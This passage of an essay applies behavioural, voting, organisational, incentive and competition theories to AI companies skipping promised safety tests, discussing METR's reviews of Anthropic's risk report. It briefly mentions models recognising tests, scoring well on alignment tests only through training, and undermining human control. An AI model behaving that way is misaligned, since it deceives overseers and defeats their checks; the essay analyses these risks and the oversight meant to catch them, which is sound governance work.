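| Any one of the five can run the whole test | 99.999% |

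The people in the first and last rows are equally reliable, and only the rule about whose action is needed has changed. The last figure is too optimistic, though, because people who know that four colleagues could do a job are more likely to leave it to them.

Colleagues rarely act independently. If the same deadline distracts all five, they will fail on the same releases. In the extreme case, either all of them act or none do, and the test happens 90% of the time. A chain can also do worse than 59%. An engineer who expects a lawyer to block publication has less reason to run the test, so the engineer's own probability of acting may fall below 0.9.

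Fogg's model could be right about all five people and still not predict that the test fails so often, because the failure rate depends on how many people have to act, which is not a fact about any one of them.

### Three reviewers and a contradictory vote

A group can also reach a decision that contradicts its stated reasons, even when every member is consistent. Suppose three reviewers decide by majority vote whether to run a test. Each supports it only if the risk is serious and the test would be informative.

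| Reviewer | Is the risk serious? | Is the test informative? | Run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company could truthfully publish that its reviewers consider the risk serious and the test informative, and then not run the test. No reviewer would have failed to do anything they wanted to do, although to an outsider it would look like hypocrisy or a lack of will. Making B more afraid of the risk would change nothing, because B already thinks it is serious.

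Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. They considered methods that accept any consistent set of individual opinions, give everyone equal weight, and settle every question in the same way, using only people's opinions on that question. When the questions are logically connected, as they are here, no such method can guarantee the group a complete and consistent set of answers.

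The company therefore has to give up voting on either the reasons or the test. The test goes ahead if the reviewers vote only on the two reasons and the company accepts whatever follows, but not if they vote only on the test. Whoever chooses the procedure decides the outcome without having to express any view about the risk. Voting on the reasons also invites dishonesty, since B could block the test by pretending to think the risk is minor.

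This exact pattern may be uncommon. Three reviewers would produce it about 9% of the time if every answer were a coin toss, and most leading AI developers have an executive who approves releases after taking advice. But if the executive asks one committee about the danger and another about the value of the test, both answers could be favourable even though few people on either committee would endorse the two together.

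Companies may still have motives. *Group Agency* (List and Pettit, 2011) argues that a group can be an agent with its own beliefs and aims if it is organised to keep them consistent. On this view it makes sense to ask what OpenAI or Google wants, although surveying the staff is not a reliable way to find out.

### Promises that pay off before anyone keeps them

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation of why organisations adopt rules and then ignore them. They argued that many formal rules exist because they bring legitimacy. A school or hospital with the offices and procedures that people expect finds it easier to get money, staff and trust, whether or not the procedures help. Following the rules strictly can get in the way of the work, so the organisation keeps them separate from what staff do each day. Managers leave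 goals vague, staff use their own judgment, and everyone assumes that others are acting in good faith. Organisations also avoid close inspection because it might expose the gap between the rules and the work.

This is decoupling, and it suggests a different explanation for a skipped safety test. A company gets much of the credit for a promise on the day it publishes it. Running the test takes time and may add little credit, since outsiders can read the promise but can't watch the test. In Fogg's model, the missing test is a lapse that a reminder or better software might correct. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that a reminder will mostly produce paperwork, and that the gap between promise and practice will outlast changes of staff and be widest where outsiders can see least.

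*Sceptical by design*, a discussion paper on AI governance (Blasco-Arcas and Lee, 2026), reports that 75% of organisations have a policy on the use of AI but fewer than half monitor their systems for accuracy or misuse. Decoupling could explain this gap, but so could low ability, because writing a policy is much easier than monitoring a system. Decoupling would be the better explanation if the gap persisted at companies that could easily afford the monitoring.

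Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule and does not follow it. In means–ends decoupling, staff follow the rule, but their work has little connection with the rule's purpose. Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling has become more common as auditors, regulators and funders have demanded proof that organisations do what they say. In response, an organisation may do the work, measure it and report on it at great expense without anyone knowing whether it helps.

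Strict enforcement of a promise to test may therefore lead developers to run uninformative tests where they would otherwise have run none. Fogg's model does not predict this. Fogg tells designers to choose effective behaviours, but they can't tell from motivation, ability and prompts whether a particular test is effective.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's current safety policy requires it to publish regular reports on the risks from its models. The company clearly put serious work into its August *Risk Report* (2026). The section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, runs to more than 60 pages. It bases its argument on eight claims and lists weaknesses in that argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

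Three METR researchers reviewed this part in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

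The last two criticisms matter most for later models. If the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, it will rise as they become more capable, and a method that might miss that rise gives little protection.

There is no failure to act here for Fogg's model to explain. People at Anthropic were willing and able to assess the risk, the policy prompted them to, and they did. But the assessment fell short of its purpose, which was to give good grounds for believing that the models were safe. Bromley and Powell's idea of means–ends decoupling describes this much better.

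"Decoupling" may still be too harsh a description, because it means a lasting separation, which a single review can't establish. The underlying science is also young. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to do well on such tests. If Cotra is right, no developer could have written a fully adequate report in August.

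Anthropic's treatment of the reviewers also counts against the idea that the report was for show. It let them read the internal version and redacted nothing from their review, although it had the right to redact or veto it. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not alter their conclusions. We would expect more resistance to inspection under Meyer and Rowan's theory. However, Anthropic might have vetoed a more damaging review, and this one was relatively lightweight because it relied only on the report.

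A more thorough review followed in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used extensive non-public data to assess the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The threshold is not much use as a warning if nobody can tell whether the models have crossed it.

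Anthropic's next reports will help to show whether the separation is lasting. If they use methods that could detect a higher risk, the August report will look like an early attempt at a hard problem, but if they only get longer, means–ends decoupling will be the better description. There is some sign that reviews affect the reports. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review of Anthropic's February report to account for changes it expected the company to make to the public version.

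### Rewarding the work that is easy to measure

Economists explain neglected work differently. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. A bonus encourages the employee to work harder, but it also draws effort towards the tasks that earn it. In their example, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

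In a simple version of Holmström and Milgrom's model, an hour of product work is as tiring as an hour of safety testing. If the bonus for an extra hour of product work is larger, the employee spends every hour on the product. The employee will do both tasks only if the two bonuses are equal. When nobody can measure how good a safety test is, the testing bonus is zero, so the employer can protect testing only by setting the product bonus to zero as well and paying a plain salary. This works because they assume that people on a salary still do a fair amount of work and are content to divide it as the employer asks.

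Suppose a salaried engineer spends 30 hours a week on a product and 10 on safety tests. The company then introduces a €20 bonus for each hour's worth of product improvement. The tests now cost the engineer €200 a week in lost bonuses, although they are as interesting as before, no harder, and come with the same reminder.

In Fogg's model, the bonus can count as lowering the engineer's motivation to test. But the model covers one behaviour at a time, so it gives an investigator no reason to look at the pay for a different one. Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts that testing will decline when rewards for product work rise, even if nobody changes the tests. It also predicts that a bonus for each completed test will lead to many quick tests, since the number of tests is easier to measure than their quality.

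Their theory, unlike Fogg's, suggests putting hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. A company could employ safety testers on a fixed salary and pay bonuses only to product engineers. This would protect the testers' time, but somebody above both groups would still have to choose between finishing a test and launching on time, and that person's rewards would matter just as much. Separating the jobs would also work less well if the testers owned shares whose value depended on the launch.

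The theory fits accounts from ethics staff at technology companies, who have described managers whose goals were revenue and monthly users. But nobody seems to have tested it on AI developers by changing their rewards and counting the safety tests they then ran. Some engineers would keep testing regardless of their bonus because they care about the result.

### What rivals are expected to do

A company's conduct can also change when nothing inside it has changed. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue that competition can lead AI companies to invest less in safety than they would all prefer. In many industries, customers, courts and regulators punish unsafe products enough to prevent this. Askell and colleagues doubt these pressures are strong enough for AI, partly because customers can't easily judge how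 safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people other than the customers.

The next table gives an invented example. The numbers show how good each outcome is for a company that must choose between a long safety test and an early launch.

| | Rival runs a long test | Rival launches early |
|---|---|---|
| Company runs a long test | 3 | 0 |
| Company launches early | 2 | 1 |

The best outcome for the company is that both companies test. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will test, testing is worth 1.8 on average (0.6 × 3) and launching early is worth 1.6 (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1), so it tests. If a rumour reduces that chance to 40%, testing is worth 1.2 and launching early 1.4, so it launches, even though its executives care about safety as much as they did before.

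Trust would not be enough if launching ahead of a careful rival were worth 4 instead of 2, because the company would do better to launch early whatever it expected the rival to do. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a fine for skipping the test, would then help. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: confidence that others will cooperate, a larger benefit when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that defects alone, and a worse outcome when everyone defects.

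Unlike Fogg's model, the competitive account predicts this change. It also predicts that companies will cut their testing at about the same time, that a company with a comfortable lead will test more, and that a rule binding every company will work better than an appeal to one company.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a more hopeful theory of competition, the "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises the standard for its whole industry. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his defence of this strategy, which he says is "hugely more effective" if the company using it is "at the frontier". Amodei also lists safety measures that cost Anthropic money, such as strong biological safeguards. If the strategy works, rivals should copy these measures. But the strategy also gives a company that cares about safety a reason to move fast. ABC News' *Anthropic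 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls for a slowdown.

The competitive account can explain both that combination and Anthropic's reluctance to pause alone, but a company that simply wanted to win might say and do the same things.

Competition doesn't fully determine what a company does. Cotra notes that after a series of incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, to improve safety. OpenAI also cancelled a major release that autumn. The incidents may have made an unsafe launch look more damaging to the companies themselves, which would fit the theory. Some executives may also have acted because they were worried.

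### Changing people or changing the rules

If the causes lie in rules and rewards, a theory of individual behaviour may do harm by directing attention away from them. Chater and Loewenstein (2023) make this argument in *The i-frame and the s-frame*. They distinguish the i-frame, which attributes social problems to individuals' thoughts and behaviour, from the s-frame, which attributes them to the system of rules, norms and institutions around those individuals. They had spent years on individual remedies, including nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, and came to think that much of this work was mistaken.

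One reason was that nudges had small effects. DellaVigna and Linos found that nudges reported in academic journals changed behaviour by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points in 126 trials run by two large American nudge units.

The other reason was that individual remedies can weaken support for stronger measures. In experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, people who learned of a nudge towards green energy became less willing to support a carbon tax. Chater and Loewenstein add that companies have long encouraged this focus on individuals. Fossil fuel companies, for instance, have promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint while opposing regulation.

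Fogg's remedies mostly target individuals. A reminder or a simpler test does not change the release date, the bonus scheme or who has the right to decide. A developer that kept missing its promised tests could announce a training course for engineers, which might satisfy critics who would otherwise have demanded a ban on untested releases. There seems to be no published case of a developer using Fogg's model this way, so this is only a warning.

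Chater and Loewenstein's argument drew many replies, which they answer in *Where next for behavioral public policy?* (2023). Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, said that he had never seen a nudge displace a reform while he was in government, and that behavioural scientists' enthusiasm for nudges would not make a list of 100 reasons why reforms fail. Zhao and Chen pointed to an analysis of many studies that found no general tendency for one environmentally friendly behaviour to discourage others. Several critics said that individual and systemic remedies work best together.

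The critics are right that displacement is not inevitable. Chater and Loewenstein accept that the two kinds of remedy can complement each other, and the carbon tax effect disappeared when Hagmann and colleagues told people how little the nudge would achieve. So anyone at an AI company who proposes a reminder should also estimate how many missed tests it would prevent.

Hallsworth objects that the distinction between the two frames "holds up poorly under scrutiny". Chater and Loewenstein reply that one changes the rules of a game and the other helps the players play it, and that a measure can do both if it affects more than one game. A ban on displaying cigarettes is a nudge for smokers, who can still buy them, but a rule for shopkeepers. Similarly, California's SB 53 imposes a rule on an AI company, but an engineer there may experience it only as one more reminder. Chater and Loewenstein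 also say that a player can be a group, and that the same distinction can arise inside an organisation.

Richard Thaler, who co-wrote *Nudge*, uses the term "permission bias" for the fact that researchers can test only what somebody gives them permission to try. An AI developer might let researchers compare two versions of a reminder, but it is much less likely to let them decide at random which models the safety team can hold back. Evidence about prompts could therefore accumulate for years while nobody learns whether giving the safety team that authority matters more.

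### Who needs to do what differently?

The best defence of Fogg's model is that companies act through people, so an investigator can apply it to individuals instead of to the company. The investigator can list everyone whose action a test requires and examine each person's motivation, ability and prompts. Behaviour scientists who work on policy often begin by asking who needs to do what differently. That question suits this approach because the answer has to name a person or group and the kind of specific behaviour Fogg insists on.

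The table answers the question for an invented company that keeps releasing models before its promised biological-misuse test is finished.

| Person | What they need to do differently | Missing factor | Why it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Start the test when the final version arrives | Prompt | The release software sends no message |
| Head of training | Supply the final version ten days before release | Ability | Training ends only four days before the date the executive chose |
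| Executive | Delay the release if the test is unfinished | Motivation | A rival plans to launch in the same week |
| Board member | Ask about unfinished tests before each release | Prompt | The executive writes the agenda |

Fogg's model works well for the engineer's case. The cause is close to the behaviour, the company can fix it in an afternoon, and everyone can see whether the fix worked. The model also helps with the five people who are each 90% reliable, as long as the investigator multiplies their probabilities instead of judging each person separately.

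The executive is the most important person on the list, and the model fits executives surprisingly well. An executive who can delay a release has the authority that engineers lack, often approved the promise, and decides at an identifiable moment. Applying the model to the executive avoids most of the problems of treating a company as a person. The executive may lack only a prompt. If nobody reports that the test is unfinished, the release goes ahead by default, and the remedy is a message to the executive two days before each launch. Ability can also be the problem, if a delay means renegotiating with a dozen customers and partners.

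When the executive knows about the unfinished test and prefers to launch, the diagnosis is low motivation to finish it. That is accurate, but it mostly shifts the question to why the executive prefers to launch. The reason is that a rival is about to launch, or that the board pays for growth. The investigator can then examine the board, the investors and the rival's executives, and will find people with motives at every step. The pattern persists because of how these people's motives affect one another, which can't be reduced to any one person's motivation.

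One way to judge how far an executive's motives explain a company's choices is to ask what would happen if somebody else had the job. If a new executive with the same powers, pay and competitors starts delaying releases, the previous one's motives were a large part of the explanation. If three executives in a row make the same choice, the job itself is probably the explanation. The comparison is imperfect because a board that wants fast launches will tend to appoint people who launch fast.

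The repair of asking who should do what helps least when nobody's behaviour is at fault. The three reviewers all voted according to their opinions, so the company needs a different voting procedure, though someone would have to introduce it. The staff who wrote Anthropic's risk report did what the policy required. "Develop a better way to detect misalignment" would name something for someone to do, but a reminder won't produce a better method.

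An investigator can also list the wrong actions. Blasco-Arcas and Lee describe a 2025 French ruling that Facebook's system for delivering job ads discriminated by gender. It showed ads for mechanic jobs almost exclusively to men. Meta had restricted how advertisers could target people, but the bias arose in the algorithm that chose who saw each ad. Everyone responsible for the restrictions could have done their part perfectly without preventing the bias.

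Blasco-Arcas and Lee suggest following a single doubt through a company, which would usefully add to the list of people. A manager asks what the doubt is about, who holds it, and whether it can reach someone with the authority to act. They also ask whether the manager can name one occasion in the past year when an internal doubt changed a decision to deploy an AI system. Their paper has not been peer reviewed and does not test the method, but the last question is hard to answer with paperwork. OpenAI could answer it by pointing to GPT-6.1 Astra. A company with no such example may have had unusually safe models that year, so the manager would also need to know how many doubts people raised and what happened to them.
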